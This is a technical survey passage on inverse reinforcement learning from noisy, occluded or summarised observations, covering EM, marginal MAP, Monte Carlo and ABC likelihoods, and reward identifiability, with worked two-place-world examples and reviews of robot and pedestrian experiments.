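In the fourth setting, the observer has a poor sensor, and his record is the distribution $u_t = P(s_t)$ over the agent's state at each step. The averages in the previous section came from the agent's true paths, but here he has to work out where the agent was before he can average anything.

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski call this a natural assumption when measurements are noisy. But a sensor doesn't usually output such a distribution. It outputs a report $o_t$, and all that anyone can measure about the sensor itself is $P(o|s)$, the probability of each report in each state. To turn a report into a distribution, the observer has to apply Bayes' rule, and that requires a prior over the states:

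$$u_t(s) \;\propto\; P(o_t|s)\,P(s).$$

The formula $u_t = P(s_t)$ does not specify the prior, and in the two-place world the answer to the whole problem depends on which prior is used.

### From blurred positions to average features

The usual route, as Kangasrääsiö and Kaski describe it, first estimates the state visitation frequencies and then the feature expectations. For $N$ paths,

$$\hat D(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_t \gamma^t\, u^i_t(s), \qquad \hat\mu = \sum_s \hat D(s)\,\phi(s).$$

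From there the observer can use any method that works from averages. Adding up the steps separately is legitimate, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. He doesn't need to know which position at step 3 goes with which position at step 4. (He does lose something. If every $u_t$ puts the agent at A or B with equal probability, it may have moved at every step or never moved, so a reward for moving would leave no trace.)

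The observer of the two-place world now has a sensor that names the right place 80% of the time, wherever the agent is. The agent still ends 75% of its steps at B, so the sensor reports B with probability $0.75\cdot 0.8 + 0.25\cdot 0.2 = 0.65$. An observer who treats the reports as correct gets $\hat\Delta = 2\ln(0.65/0.35) \approx 1.24$ instead of 2.20. After 1,600 steps, his 95% interval is narrow, from 1.03 to 1.44, but excludes the correct value of 2.20.

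A more careful observer allows for the sensor's errors. He doesn't know which state the agent prefers, so he uses an even prior. He then gives B a probability of 0.8 after a report of B and 0.2 after a report of A. His average probability for B is $0.65\cdot 0.8 + 0.35\cdot 0.2 = 0.59$, which gives $\hat\Delta \approx 0.73$, a worse estimate than he would get by ignoring the errors.

The observer's estimate is too low because it has been pulled toward one half twice. The agent's true share of B is 0.75, which is 0.25 above one half. The sensor's errors multiply that distance by 0.6, leaving 0.15, and the even prior multiplies it by 0.6 again, leaving 0.09. If the prior matched the agent's real habits, the probability of B would be 0.923 after a report of B and 0.429 after a report of A. Weighted by how often each report occurs, these average to exactly 0.75. But the observer can't use that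 prior, because the agent's habits are what he is trying to find out.

### Using the policy as the prior

Bogert, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, got around this circle with a standard procedure for incomplete data. Let $Y$ be what the observer recorded of a path, $Z$ the part he missed and $f(Y,Z)$ the features of the complete path. Starting from arbitrary weights $\theta$, expectation-maximization (EM) alternates between two steps:

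1. In the E-step, the observer uses the policy for the current weights to calculate how probable each possible $Z$ is, and averages the features accordingly:

$$\hat f = \sum_Y \tilde P(Y)\sum_Z P(Z|Y;\theta)\, f(Y,Z),$$

   where $\tilde P(Y)$ is the share of recorded paths that look like $Y$.

2. In the M-step, he fits maximum-entropy weights to $\hat f$ as if he had observed it directly.

The observer repeats both steps until the weights stop changing. With a noisy sensor, $Y$ is the series of sensor readings and $Z$ is the agent's entire path.

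In the two-place world, a guess $p$ for the agent's share of steps at B leads to the new guess

$$p_{\text{new}} = 0.65\cdot\frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.2\,(1-p)} + 0.35\cdot\frac{0.2\,p}{0.2\,p + 0.8\,(1-p)}.$$

The guesses start at 0.50 and then go to 0.59, 0.65, 0.68 and 0.70. After ten rounds the guess is 0.745, and the limit is 0.75, which gives the true $\Delta$. The careful observer's mistake was to stop after the first round, at 0.59.

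With only two places, the share of B reports is $r = 0.2 + 0.6\,p$, so the observer can solve directly for $p = (r - 0.2)/0.6$. EM is useful when there are too many possible paths to write down such an equation.

Correcting the bias does not recover the information the sensor lost. For 16 steps, the standard error of the corrected $\hat\Delta$ is about 2.12, compared with 1.15 for clean data, so the observer needs about 3.4 times as many steps to reach the same precision. He would need 1.75 times as many if the sensor were 90% accurate, and 33 times as many if it were 60% accurate.

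Short records also fail to give a finite estimate more often. If more than 80% of the reports are B, the shortcut gives a $p$ above 1, and no finite estimate exists. This happens in about 13% of 16-step records. When the observer sees each state exactly, it happens only if all 16 steps end at B, which occurs 1% of the time.

In larger problems, EM can also converge to weights that are only locally optimal. Bogert and colleagues therefore ran it from ten random starting points in their simulations and kept the result with the highest entropy, which is not necessarily the one that makes the observations most probable. They also used the exponential form from the complete-data case as an approximation, because the exact maximum-entropy distribution has no convenient formula when data are missing.

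### Why the best guess at each step is not enough

One alternative is to replace each report with the most probable state and treat the resulting path as error-free. In the two-place world, this means taking every sensor reading as correct, which gives an estimate of 1.24.

Replacing each distribution with its most likely state can fail even when the observer knows the agent's habits. Suppose the sensor is right only 70% of the time and the observer already knows that the agent ends three quarters of its steps at B. After a report of A, the probability of B is still $0.225/(0.225 + 0.175) \approx 0.56$, so the observer's best guess is B at every step, whatever the sensor reports. Together, these guesses describe an agent that never goes to A, so the inferred $\Delta$ is infinite.

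Bogert, Gui and Doshi (2022), in *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy*, show in general why unlimited data helps one approach and not the other. For a path $X$ and a report $\omega$, they require

$$\sum_X P(X)\,f(X) = \sum_\omega \tilde P(\omega)\sum_X P(X|\omega)\,f(X).$$

With unlimited data, the observed frequency $\tilde P(\omega)$ equals the true probability $P(\omega)$. By Bayes' rule, $P(\omega)P(X|\omega) = P(\omega|X)P(X)$, and for each $X$ the probabilities $P(\omega|X)$ add up to 1. The right side of the requirement therefore reduces to the left, so the true distribution satisfies it. If the observer replaces the distribution $P(X|\omega)$ with the most probable $X$, the right side generally does not reduce to the left.

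In tests on many randomly generated problems, the version that kept the uncertainty improved with more observations until it matched a control that knew the exact report frequencies. The version that used best guesses stopped improving at a larger error.

Shahryari and Doshi compared the two approaches with real robots, in the case of the intruder that tracks a patrol robot mainly by sound. Loudness falls with the square of the distance, so a single reading indicates how far away the patroller is, but it takes a change in loudness to show which way it is going. For a robot moving in a straight line at constant speed, the squared distance is a quadratic function of time, and the loudness within one step has the form

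$$I(t) = \frac{k}{at^2 + bt + c}.$$

The intruder fits this curve to a few readings and uses the fitted numbers as the report for that step. It is infeasible to list every path that might have produced a series of reports, so the E-step samples paths using Gibbs sampling, which changes one step of a path at a time.

In simulation, this method predicted the patroller's behaviour better than picking the most probable position and action at each step, especially with a lot of noise. In the physical trials, the intruder had 30 minutes to learn the patrol and reach its goal unseen. It succeeded in 7 of 10 runs with EM, 4 of 10 with best guesses and 1 of 10 when it set off at a random time. Learning the patrol clearly helped, but the difference between 7 and 4 could easily be luck, so the case for EM over best guesses depends on the simulations and the argument above.

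### Pedestrians on video

To forecast where people in a video would walk, Kitani and colleagues divided the ground into cells and made the reward a weighted sum of features such as pavement, grass and the distance to the nearest car. With $u_t$ for the position that the tracking software reports, their model gives a path and its reports the joint probability

$$P(s, u) \;\propto\; \exp\sum_t \big[\theta\cdot f(s_t) + \theta_o \ln p(u_t|s_t)\big],$$

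where $p(u_t|s_t)$ is a bell curve around the true position. Here $u_t$ is a measurement and not yet a distribution over states, so no prior is hidden inside it. The reward supplies the prior. If the tracker loses a pedestrian for a few seconds, the model fills the gap with the kind of route that people prefer.

With $\theta_o = 1$, the formula is Bayes' rule. Kitani and colleagues adjust $\theta_o$ during training so that the model relies less on an imprecise tracker. Dividing $\theta_o$ by four is equivalent to doubling the assumed spread of the tracker's errors, so training in effect estimates how precise the tracker is.

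It can do so because it maximizes $\ln P(s|u)$, the log-probability of the pedestrians' states given the reports, which can only be calculated if the states are known as well as the reports. For learning the reward, the method is therefore closer to the setting with error-free paths than its place in the taxonomy suggests. The noise matters mainly after training, when the model is used to interpret a new track.

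The data were 92 videos of two outdoor scenes, in which people walked through, approached a car or left one. Kitani and colleagues' model had 40 features and trained on 80% of the data. One measure of success was the average log-loss per step, which is low if the model gives high probability to the steps that people actually took. Given the start and destination but no tracker output, the model scored 1.594, compared with 1.935 for a model that looked only one step ahead, 2.152 for one that copied the most common moves in each cell, and 2.197 for a random walk. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 20%, 14%, 12% and 11% for the pedestrian's actual next step.

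Adding the tracker's output lowered the log-loss only to 1.559. The benefit is much clearer in the average distance between the estimated path and the true one. This fell from 52.1 pixels to 1.4 for a tracker that kept only confident detections and so had many gaps, and from 19.9 to 5.3 for a tracker without gaps that tended to drift off the pedestrian. Long gaps therefore did less harm to the final estimate than confident errors. In a harder test, the model also had to infer the destination, and for most activities its forecasts were close to their best after it had seen about 30% of the track.

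Nobody knows the true rewards of the people in these videos, so the tests measure prediction accuracy. The transfer between scenes is the most informative result about the reward, because a record of which cells people usually cross could not be used in a new scene. Weights learned in the first scene gave an average forecasting error of 7.5 pixels in the second, compared with 9.0 for weights learned in the second scene itself. Kitani and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of videos from the first scene. In the opposite direction, transfer raised the error slightly, from 9.9 to 10.4.

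### Gaps in the record

Sometimes the sensor is accurate but something blocks its view, which is called occlusion. The distribution $u_t$ then puts all its probability on one state at each visible step and spreads it over several states at each hidden step.

The easiest response is to drop the hidden steps. This does no harm in the two-place world if people walk past the camera at random moments, because three quarters of the remaining steps still end at B. But suppose trees cover B. All the visible steps are then at A, and an observer who drops the others will conclude that the agent avoids B. An observer who knows where the trees are loses nothing, because an agent he can't see must be at B. Bogert, Gui and Doshi use a similar scenario, in which a radio tower tracks a fugitive and often misses signals from behind a mountain range, so a missing signal is evidence that the fugitive is there.

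Bogert and colleagues tested their 2016 method on a simulated fugitive who crosses a grid of twelve sectors, some of them forested, while a drone watches. They measured how much value the fugitive would lose by following the policy that is best for the inferred reward. When they dropped the hidden steps from ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, this loss stayed well above zero for up to 50 paths, because the method cannot learn the weight of a feature that is active only under the trees. With EM the loss eventually reached zero. An older method that ignores hidden states but searches for the weights differently also reached zero loss. However, that method requires the same sectors to be hidden on every path, while EM still worked when the forest cover changed between paths.

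Their second experiment hid part of each action. A person sorted 24 balls into two bins by colour. Half of the balls were soft clay and needed a gentle grip, but the cameras could not record how hard the person squeezed. The only clue was time, since a gentle grip takes slightly longer on average. A robot arm then sorted the same kinds of balls using a reward learned from this one demonstration:

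| Method | Sorted correctly | Dropped | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the grip | 23 | 1 | 11 |
| Older method for hidden states | 21 | 3 | 5 |
| EM | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Grip included in the record | 23 | 1 | 0 |

The robot that learned with EM did as well as the one that learned from the complete record, but their rewards differed. With the complete record, which included the grip, the weight for gentle handling was 0.50 for each colour of clay. With EM, it was 0.37 for one colour and 0.011 for the other. The smaller weight still produced the right grip here, but it might not for a robot that had more to gain from working fast.

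Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2019) extend the method in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Occlusion*. They update the reward estimate as new demonstrations arrive and derive a probabilistic bound on its error that also holds when paths are partly hidden.

Gaps and sensor errors often come together. In *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, which appeared as a preprint in 2021 and at a conference in 2022, Suresh and Doshi look for the weights with the highest posterior probability:

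$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta\; P(\theta)\prod_{\text{records}}\;\sum_{\tau} P(\tau|\theta)\prod_t P(o_t|s_t,a_t),$$

where $\tau$ runs over the possible true paths, with a further sum over the missing reports. This has the same ingredients as EM plus a prior on the weights, but the algorithm climbs the posterior directly instead of alternating between two steps. To keep the sum manageable, it searches forwards from the last report before a gap and backwards from the first report after it, and considers only the reports that both searches reach.

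In a simulated forest world, Suresh and Doshi could compare the inferred weights directly with the true ones. A fugitive wants to reach one sector and avoid two others, and the drone's sensor misplaces him 30% of the time near a hidden tunnel. From ten paths of 15 steps, with four gaps in each, the method inferred weights of −0.72 and −0.84 for the two dangers and 0.69 for the goal. The true weights were −0.5, −1 and 0.1. The signs and the order of the two dangers are right, but the inferred weight on the goal is about seven times the true one. Suresh and Doshi say the method keeps the general trend of the rewards, which is fair, but the inferred weights would mislead someone who wanted to know what risks the fugitive would take to reach his goal.

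In their larger experiment, the onion-sorting robot mentioned near the start watched twelve recordings of a person who inspected onions on a conveyor belt and threw the blemished ones into a bin. Other people sometimes blocked the camera, but this affected only about four of the 135 steps in a recording. The vision software was a bigger problem, because it was wrong about 30% of the time. The robot then sorted 50 artificial onions with each of two learned rewards. With the reward learned by Suresh and Doshi's method, 23 of the 25 onions in the bin were blemished, and 7 blemished ones stayed on the table. With the reward learned by a version of EM that included the same sensor model, 16 of the 26 in the bin were blemished, and 9 blemished ones stayed on the table.

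On recordings from this task, the new method was also more than ten times faster than EM. A third method, which modelled neither the errors nor the gaps, was the worst at recovering the person's behaviour. The physical comparison is less exact than it looks, because one run had 30 blemished onions and the other had 25, and because a robot with the right reward will still make mistakes if it misjudges an onion.

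The observer may also pick up signals that have nothing to do with the agent. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Process for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (Bogert and Doshi, 2022) addresses environments that the observer only partly controls. In the paper's tests, only perfect knowledge of the agent's path did better than its method.

### Reports that fit several explanations

So far the reports have been enough to determine how often the agent was in each place, but they usually aren't when there are more places than kinds of report. Bogert and Kothe (2023), in *The Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy*, give an example that also applies to an agent with three places. The sensor has two possible reports, and it gives the first with probability 0.95 in places 1 and 3 and 0.55 in place 2. Over a long time, 90% of the reports are of the first kind.

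Solving $0.95 - 0.4\,p_2 = 0.9$ shows that the agent spends one eighth of its time in place 2. The sensor behaves identically in places 1 and 3, so no amount of data can determine how the other seven eighths divide between them. To find the split, the observer needs an assumption about the reward. If only place 1 has a feature of its own, the maximum-entropy model gives places 2 and 3 equal shares. Place 3 then also gets one eighth, which leaves three quarters for place 1.

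The reports determine the first share and the assumed features determine the rest. If the agent actually likes place 3, the observer will credit place 1 with visits that went to place 3, and his model will still predict the reports perfectly. *Notes on Generalizing the Maximum Entropy Principle to Uncertain Data* (2021) makes the same dependence explicit. With complete paths, the observer calculates the average features once and they stay fixed while he tries different models, but with uncertain reports, the averages depend partly on the model.

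When several distributions fit both the reports and the assumed features, Bogert and Kothe choose the one with the highest entropy. They also show that the true distribution's entropy can be no higher than this. But the observer can't calculate how much information the sensor lost without knowing the true distribution's entropy.

They claim that this solution is unique because mixing two maximum-entropy distributions with the same features always gives another one, but that isn't true of all such mixtures. For example, if a single feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2 in three places, the square of the middle probability equals the product of the outer two in every maximum-entropy distribution. An equal mixture of one distribution that puts most of its probability on the first place and another that puts most on the last breaks this rule. Running the search from several starting points is therefore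 still a sensible precaution.

### A wrong sensor model

Every correction in this section uses $P(o|s)$, which the observer must know or estimate. Suppose the observer of the two-place world believes that his sensor is right 90% of the time, but it is right only 80% of the time. He sees B in 65% of the reports, solves $0.1 + 0.8\,p = 0.65$ and gets $p = 0.6875$, so $\hat\Delta \approx 1.58$. After 1,600 steps, his 95% interval runs from about 1.30 to 1.85 and excludes the true value of 2.20.

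The fit won't warn him. His model predicts that 65% of the reports will be B, and 65% of them are. Successive reports are independent in this world, so their order contains no further evidence either. Other assumptions about the sensor fit just as well:

| Assumed accuracy | Inferred share at B | Inferred $\Delta$ | Predicted share of B reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.65 | 1.24 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 1.58 | 0.65 |
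| 80% (true) | 0.75 | 2.20 | 0.65 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 3.89 | 0.65 |
| 65% | 1.00 | infinite | 0.65 |

An observer who overestimates the sensor's accuracy mistakes its errors for the agent's choices and concludes that the agent cares less than it does. Underestimating the accuracy makes the agent seem to care more than it does, and the error in the estimate grows faster in this direction. Only an assumed accuracy between 50% and 65% would be inconsistent with the data, because even an agent that was always at B could not then produce so many B reports.

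In larger environments, an observer can sometimes detect sensor errors from the record itself. A pedestrian can't cross a car park and return within a second, so reports that jump back and forth must contain errors, and the transition probabilities help to estimate how many. This works better the more the environment restricts the agent's movements, and the two-place world doesn't restrict them at all.

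A more reliable remedy is to test the sensor on an agent whose position is known. In the example, the agent always starts at A, so the observer can take one reading before the first step of each of 100 paths. He should see about 20 errors where he expected 10. These readings show how accurate the sensor is at A, though it might be more or less accurate at B.

A second sensor also helps the observer check the accuracy they have assumed. Two independent sensors that are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of the steps, while an observer who assumed 90% accuracy would expect 82%. The check fails if the sensors tend to be wrong at the same moments, as two cameras in the same fog would be. Bogert and Kothe's framework accommodates several sensors.

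Suresh and Doshi measured the error rate of their vision software beforehand and argue that this makes it fairly realistic to assume a known sensor model. That is probably true for a fixed camera in a factory. But they attribute some of the misclassified onions to changing light, so an error rate measured in the morning may not hold in the afternoon.

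## Any record of a path as a summary, and how the four kinds compare

A sensor model gives the probability of each report in each state. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski extend this idea from single states to whole paths. Their summary function $\sigma$ gives the probability $P(z|\xi)$ that a true path $\xi$ leaves the record $z$, which can be anything from a complete log to a single number. An earlier workshop paper, *Inference of Strategic Behavior based on Incomplete Observation Data* (Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, 2017), called $\sigma$ an observation noise model, but $\sigma$ also covers records without noise, such as a correctly measured duration.

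The observer doesn't know which path the agent took, so he adds up all the paths that could have left the record. For $N$ independent paths with records $z_1, \dots, z_N$,

$$L(\theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{\xi} P(z_i|\xi)\,P(\xi|\theta),$$

where $P(\xi|\theta)$ is the probability that an agent with parameters $\theta$ takes the path $\xi$. The parameters usually describe the reward, but Kangasrääsiö and Kaski allow them to include any unknown part of the MDP.

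Suppose the agent in the two-place world starts at A and takes two steps, and the observer learns only that it changed place once. Of the four possible paths, A–A–B and A–B–B fit this record, so its likelihood is $(1-p)p + p^2 = p$. That is 3/4 if $\Delta = 2\ln 3$ and 1/2 if $\Delta = 0$. An observer who starts with even odds on these two hypotheses ends with a probability of 0.6 for the first, the same as after seeing a single step end at B. Seeing the full path would have given 0.69 if it was A–B–B and 0.43 if it was A–A–B.

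### The four kinds as choices of σ

For error-free paths, $\sigma$ copies the path. Only one path can then produce a given record, so the sum has one term, and the likelihood is again a product with one factor per step.

For blurred states, $\sigma$ draws a report $o_t$ at each step with probability $P(o_t|s_t)$, and the observer calculates $u_t$ from the reports. Expectation-maximization also averages over the hidden paths, but Kangasrääsiö and Kaski consider it unsuitable when the noise is heavy or most of the path is missing. When the observer sees only a path's duration, nearly all of the path is missing.

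Feature averages need a small adjustment. For one path, $\sigma$ returns the discounted sum of its features, $m_i$, but the observer here has only the average over $N$ paths. He therefore can't multiply the likelihoods of separate records, and has to sum the probabilities of all sets of $N$ paths with the observed average. When the averages are sufficient statistics, he loses no information about the reward by seeing only them.

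A known policy does not fit the scheme, because no rule can calculate it exactly from a finite number of paths. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that an observer with unlimited paths learns their distribution, and from that the policy in every state the agent can reach through its own choices. A known policy therefore gives the observer everything that unlimited error-free paths would, plus the policy in the states those paths never reach.

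### Three ways to compute the likelihood

The exact method lists every path that could have produced the record and adds up the terms. It requires finite sets of states and actions and a maximum path length, and it fails when there are too many paths to list. With four actions, there are nearly 17 million possible sequences of twelve choices.

The Monte Carlo method replaces the list with a sample. For each candidate $\theta$, it finds the optimal policy, simulates $M$ paths with it and averages the probability that each simulated path would have left the record:

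$$\hat L(\theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} P(z_i|\xi_m).$$

The probability of the path drops out of the formula because likely paths already appear more often in the sample. The observer no longer needs a formula for the transition probabilities, only a simulator of the environment, and the states and actions can be continuous.

This method fails when none of the simulated paths could have produced the observed record, because the estimated likelihood is then zero. For example, suppose the agent in the two-place world takes twelve steps and ends nine of them at B. If the record is the number nine, about 258 of 1,000 simulated paths will match it when $\Delta = 2\ln 3$. If the record is the path itself, its probability is only 0.00117, and there is a 31% chance that none of the 1,000 will match. For a full path of 24 steps, with 18 ending at B, a match would be very unlikely.

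Kangasrääsiö and Kaski suggest adding a small constant such as $1/M$ to each estimated probability. This prevents zeros but weakens the evidence. For example, the twelve-step path is 4.8 times as probable under $\Delta = 2\ln 3$ as under $\Delta = 0$, but adding 0.001 to both probabilities reduces the ratio to about 1.7. The distortion disappears as the sample grows.

The third method, approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), never evaluates $P(z|\xi)$. It runs each simulated path through $\sigma$ to get a simulated record, measures how far the simulated records $Z_{\text{sim}}$ are from the real ones $Z$ with a discrepancy function $\delta$, and accepts near misses:

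$$\tilde L_\varepsilon(\theta) = P\big(\delta(Z_{\text{sim}}, Z) \le \varepsilon \,\big|\, \theta\big).$$

If $\delta$ is zero only for identical records, setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the exact likelihood, but then almost no simulation counts as a match. A larger $\varepsilon$ makes the probability easier to estimate but distinguishes less sharply between rewards. For example, an agent is 8.1 times as likely to end exactly 12 of 16 steps at B under $\Delta = 2\ln 3$ as under $\Delta = 0$. If any count from 10 to 14 is accepted as a match, the ratio falls to 3.8.

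ABC also depends on the choice of $\delta$, since whatever $\delta$ doesn't compare has no effect on the result. For instance, an observer who compares only average durations loses any information in their spread. There is no general rule for choosing $\delta$, but Kangasrääsiö and Kaski recommend basing the choice on knowledge of the task or on a classifier trained to tell real records from simulated ones.

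All three methods must solve the agent's planning problem again for every candidate $\theta$. To limit the number of candidates, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates between the values already computed and gives the uncertainty of each estimate. They use it to choose a next candidate whose likelihood may be high. For ABC, they set $\varepsilon$ to the lowest discrepancy that the Gaussian process predicts for any $\theta$. This is practical, but some $\theta$ will always appear to fit well, even if the model of the agent is wrong and every $\theta$ fits the data badly.

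The methods also assume that the observer knows $\sigma$, or for ABC can at least run it. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski suggest estimating an unknown $\sigma$ from cases that include both the full path and its summary. An observer with enough such cases could infer the reward directly from the paths, so estimating $\sigma$ helps mainly when full paths are rare and summaries are plentiful.

### Testing the methods on grids and menus

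The first experiments simulate Alice's commute. An agent starts on a random cell at the edge of a square grid and walks to a goal at the centre, which gives a large reward and ends the episode. Each step carries a penalty of 0.05, and some cells have features, such as swamp or forest, that add a further penalty. The observer sees only the starting cell and the number of steps, and has to infer the penalty for each feature, which he knows is between 0 and 1.

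Kangasrääsiö and Kaski compared the three methods on grids 9 and 11 cells wide. To keep the exact method feasible, they dropped paths longer than twelve steps, which left 97% and 93% of the data. With N = 30, they found no statistically significant difference between the exact and approximate methods in how close their estimated costs came to the true ones or how well the methods predicted the durations of new paths. All three did better than random guesses. A test of this size could miss a modest difference, but the likelihoods also look similar when plotted. The two approximate methods also worked on larger grids, where the exact method was too slow.

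The exact method is slow because it lists paths one by one, which isn't necessary when the record is a duration. An observer could put all the probability on the starting cell, move it forward one step at a time, and note how much of it first reaches the goal at each step. The work then grows in proportion to the number of steps. Durations have structure that makes this shortcut possible, so the speed comparison applies only to a $\sigma$ with no structure to exploit.

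In one example with two features, the data determined the ratio of the penalties well but left their scale uncertain. This is probably because a strictly optimal agent reveals the scale of its rewards only through comparison with a known reward, here the penalty for each step. Ignoring discounting and failed moves, an agent penalized 0.33 for crossing a swamp cell will walk up to six extra steps to avoid it, and one penalized 0.67 will walk about twelve. A small grid has few detours long enough to distinguish the two agents.

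The data do not always determine the ratio more accurately than the scale. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski show a second data set that determined both costs accurately and a third that determined neither. They chose evenly spaced true costs (0.33 and 0.67 with two features) partly to make them easier to identify, so other combinations might be harder.

Their second experiment used data from people searching for an item in a drop-down menu. The record contained only how long each search took and whether the item was in the menu. In the model, a user looks at one of eight items at a time, loses one point per millisecond and gains 10,000 points for finding the item or for correctly giving up. The user loses 10,000 points for giving up when the item is there.

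The unknowns were the duration of one eye fixation, the time to select an item with the mouse, and the probability that the user remembers the whole menu after the first look. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski used ABC because the environment exists only as a computer program and because simulated times almost never match real ones to the millisecond. They tried 1,000 candidates and trained a policy for each on five million simulated searches.

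The prior for the fixation duration centred on 300 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 100, and the posterior centred on about 260, so the data moved the estimate only moderately. The other two parameters remained more uncertain. Longer fixations increase the total time and better memory reduces it, so a change in one can partly offset a change in the other. The table compares the means in the data with those that the most probable parameters predict. A saccade is a jump of the eyes between fixations.

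| Measure | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Completion time, item absent | 430 ms | 470 ms |
| Completion time, item present | 980 ms | 970 ms |
| Saccades, item absent | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Saccades, item present | 3.1 | 2.2 |

The fit used only the completion times, so the saccades test the model on the part of the path that the record left out. The model predicts more than twice as many saccades when the item is present as when it is absent, but real users made only slightly more. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski say that the model reproduces the general features of the data, which is a fair description of the fit to completion times but overstates the match to eye movements.

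This experiment is also less about values than the word "reward" suggests. Fixation time and selection time count as reward parameters because each millisecond reduces the user's reward, but Kangasrääsiö and Kaski assumed in advance that the user wants to find the item quickly. They learned from the data how fast people act and how well they remember menus.

The later paper *Adversarial Imitation Learning On Aggregated Data* (Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble, 2023) also learns from aggregated records, but reduces computation by not completely solving the planning problem for every candidate reward. It aims to generate behaviour whose aggregated statistics are distributed like the experts', so it measures success by the match to the record. That match doesn't show how uncertain the reward remains.

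### Whether the list is a ladder

The list seems to run from more information to less. Skalse and colleagues give a definition that makes this testable. Write $f(R)$ for everything an observer would learn from unlimited data of one kind if the agent's reward were $R$, and $g(R)$ for the same with another kind. Then $f$ is no more ambiguous than $g$ if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2) \qquad\text{for all } R_1, R_2.$$

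Any two rewards that produce the same data of the first kind also produce the same data of the second kind. This always holds if the second kind can be calculated from the first.

A known policy never leaves the reward more ambiguous than the other three kinds of observation do. Given the starting distribution and the transition probabilities, the policy fixes the probability of every path, and therefore the distribution of every summary of a path. The distribution of error-free paths in turn fixes the feature averages and, if the sensor is known, the distribution of its reports.

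Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a soft-optimal agent, the policy and the paths differ only in what they reveal about transitions the agent can't reach, such as those at a place with no road to it. For a strictly optimal agent, they also differ in what they reveal about places the agent could visit but doesn't. The rewards at those places can vary a great deal, as long as visiting them doesn't become optimal.

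When the reward can depend on the action, observing more paths does not remove the free choice of $v$ in the formula of Cao and colleagues. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this limitation to continuous states and actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces it to economics, where Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that it is essentially the only ambiguity in models of repeated choice.

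The ranking of the four kinds of observation also holds only if all four are observations of the same agent. In the two-place world, for example, a soft-optimal agent's average time at B, a single number, reveals more about $\Delta$ than a strictly optimal agent's entire policy.

Feature averages and blurred states, in the lower part of the list, have no fixed order. Skalse and colleagues don't discuss these two kinds, but their definition applies to them. In a world with three places, A, B and C, suppose an agent can move from any place to any other or stay. With $\gamma = 1/2$ and $\lambda = 1$, a soft-optimal agent ends each step at a given place with probability proportional to $e^{R/2}$. One observer knows the average discounted time at B. Another has a sensor that recognizes C but can't tell A from B. The table shows what each would see for three different rewards, with the agent starting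 at A and $R(A) = 0$.

| $R(B)$ | $R(C)$ | Shares of A, B and C | Average time at B | Reports of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.58 | −2.20 | 3/8, 1/2, 1/8 | 0.50 | 12.5% |
| −1.39 | −1.39 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.25 | 25% |

The observer with the average can't distinguish the first reward from the second, and the observer with the sensor can't distinguish the first from the third. Neither could calculate the other's data from their own. If they pooled their data, they would know the shares of B and C, and therefore of A, and could recover all the rewards up to a constant. Skalse and colleagues prove that when neither of two kinds of data can be calculated from the other, combining them always leaves less ambiguity than either kind alone.

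Which observer is better off therefore depends on the features and the sensor. With one feature per place, the averages would determine all three shares, and the first observer would be better off. If the sensor reported the right place 80% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time, the second observer could solve for the shares and calculate any feature average from them.

The ordering does not account for how much data the observer needs, which Skalse and colleagues leave to future work. In the two-place world, a sensor that is right 80% of the time is no more ambiguous than perfect sight, although the observer needs more steps to reach the same precision.

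Ambiguity also matters more for some purposes than for others. Skalse and colleagues treat each use of the reward as another calculation from it, so the ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same result. Within a fixed environment, the paths of strictly optimal or soft-optimal agents are enough to find an optimal policy, even though they leave the reward uncertain.

This can fail completely if the environment changes and the reward may depend on where an action leads. Suppose a road takes Alice to the lake nine times in ten and to a car park otherwise. A bonus of 1 for arriving at the lake and a penalty of 9 for arriving at the car park cancel on average, so her choices can't reveal them. If roadworks make the two outcomes equally likely, the same bonus and penalty average −4. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the transition probabilities have changed,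 we can pick any average and find a reward that fits the old data and gives that average under the new probabilities. This particular ambiguity does not arise if the reward depends only on the state and the action.

### A record that loses the answer

All four kinds determine $\Delta$ in the two-place world if the data are good enough, but a general summary may not. Suppose the observer records only how many times the agent changes place. He doesn't see where it starts, and the starting place is random, with the same probabilities as the agent's long-run shares. When $\Delta = 2\ln 3$, every place on the path, including the first, is then B with probability 3/4, independently of the others. The agent changes place between two successive observations with probability

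$$2p(1-p) = 2\cdot\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} = 0.375.$$

An agent with $\Delta = -2\ln 3$ is at A three quarters of the time and changes place as often as the first agent. Swapping the names A and B turns each path of the first agent into an equally probable path of the second with the same number of changes. The record therefore has the same distribution for $\Delta = +2.20$ and $\Delta = -2.20$, however long the paths are and however many the observer sees. The observer learns how strongly the agent prefers one place to the other, but not which place it prefers.

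A single estimate would hide this. With a prior that is symmetric around zero, the posterior has two equal peaks and a mean of exactly zero. Yet after 1,600 steps with about 600 changes, the observer can practically rule out $\Delta = 0$, under which he would expect 800 changes with a standard deviation of 20. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski used the mean of the likelihood as their estimate in the grid worlds because the likelihoods were sometimes broad, but the mean would be among the worst choices for a record like this one.

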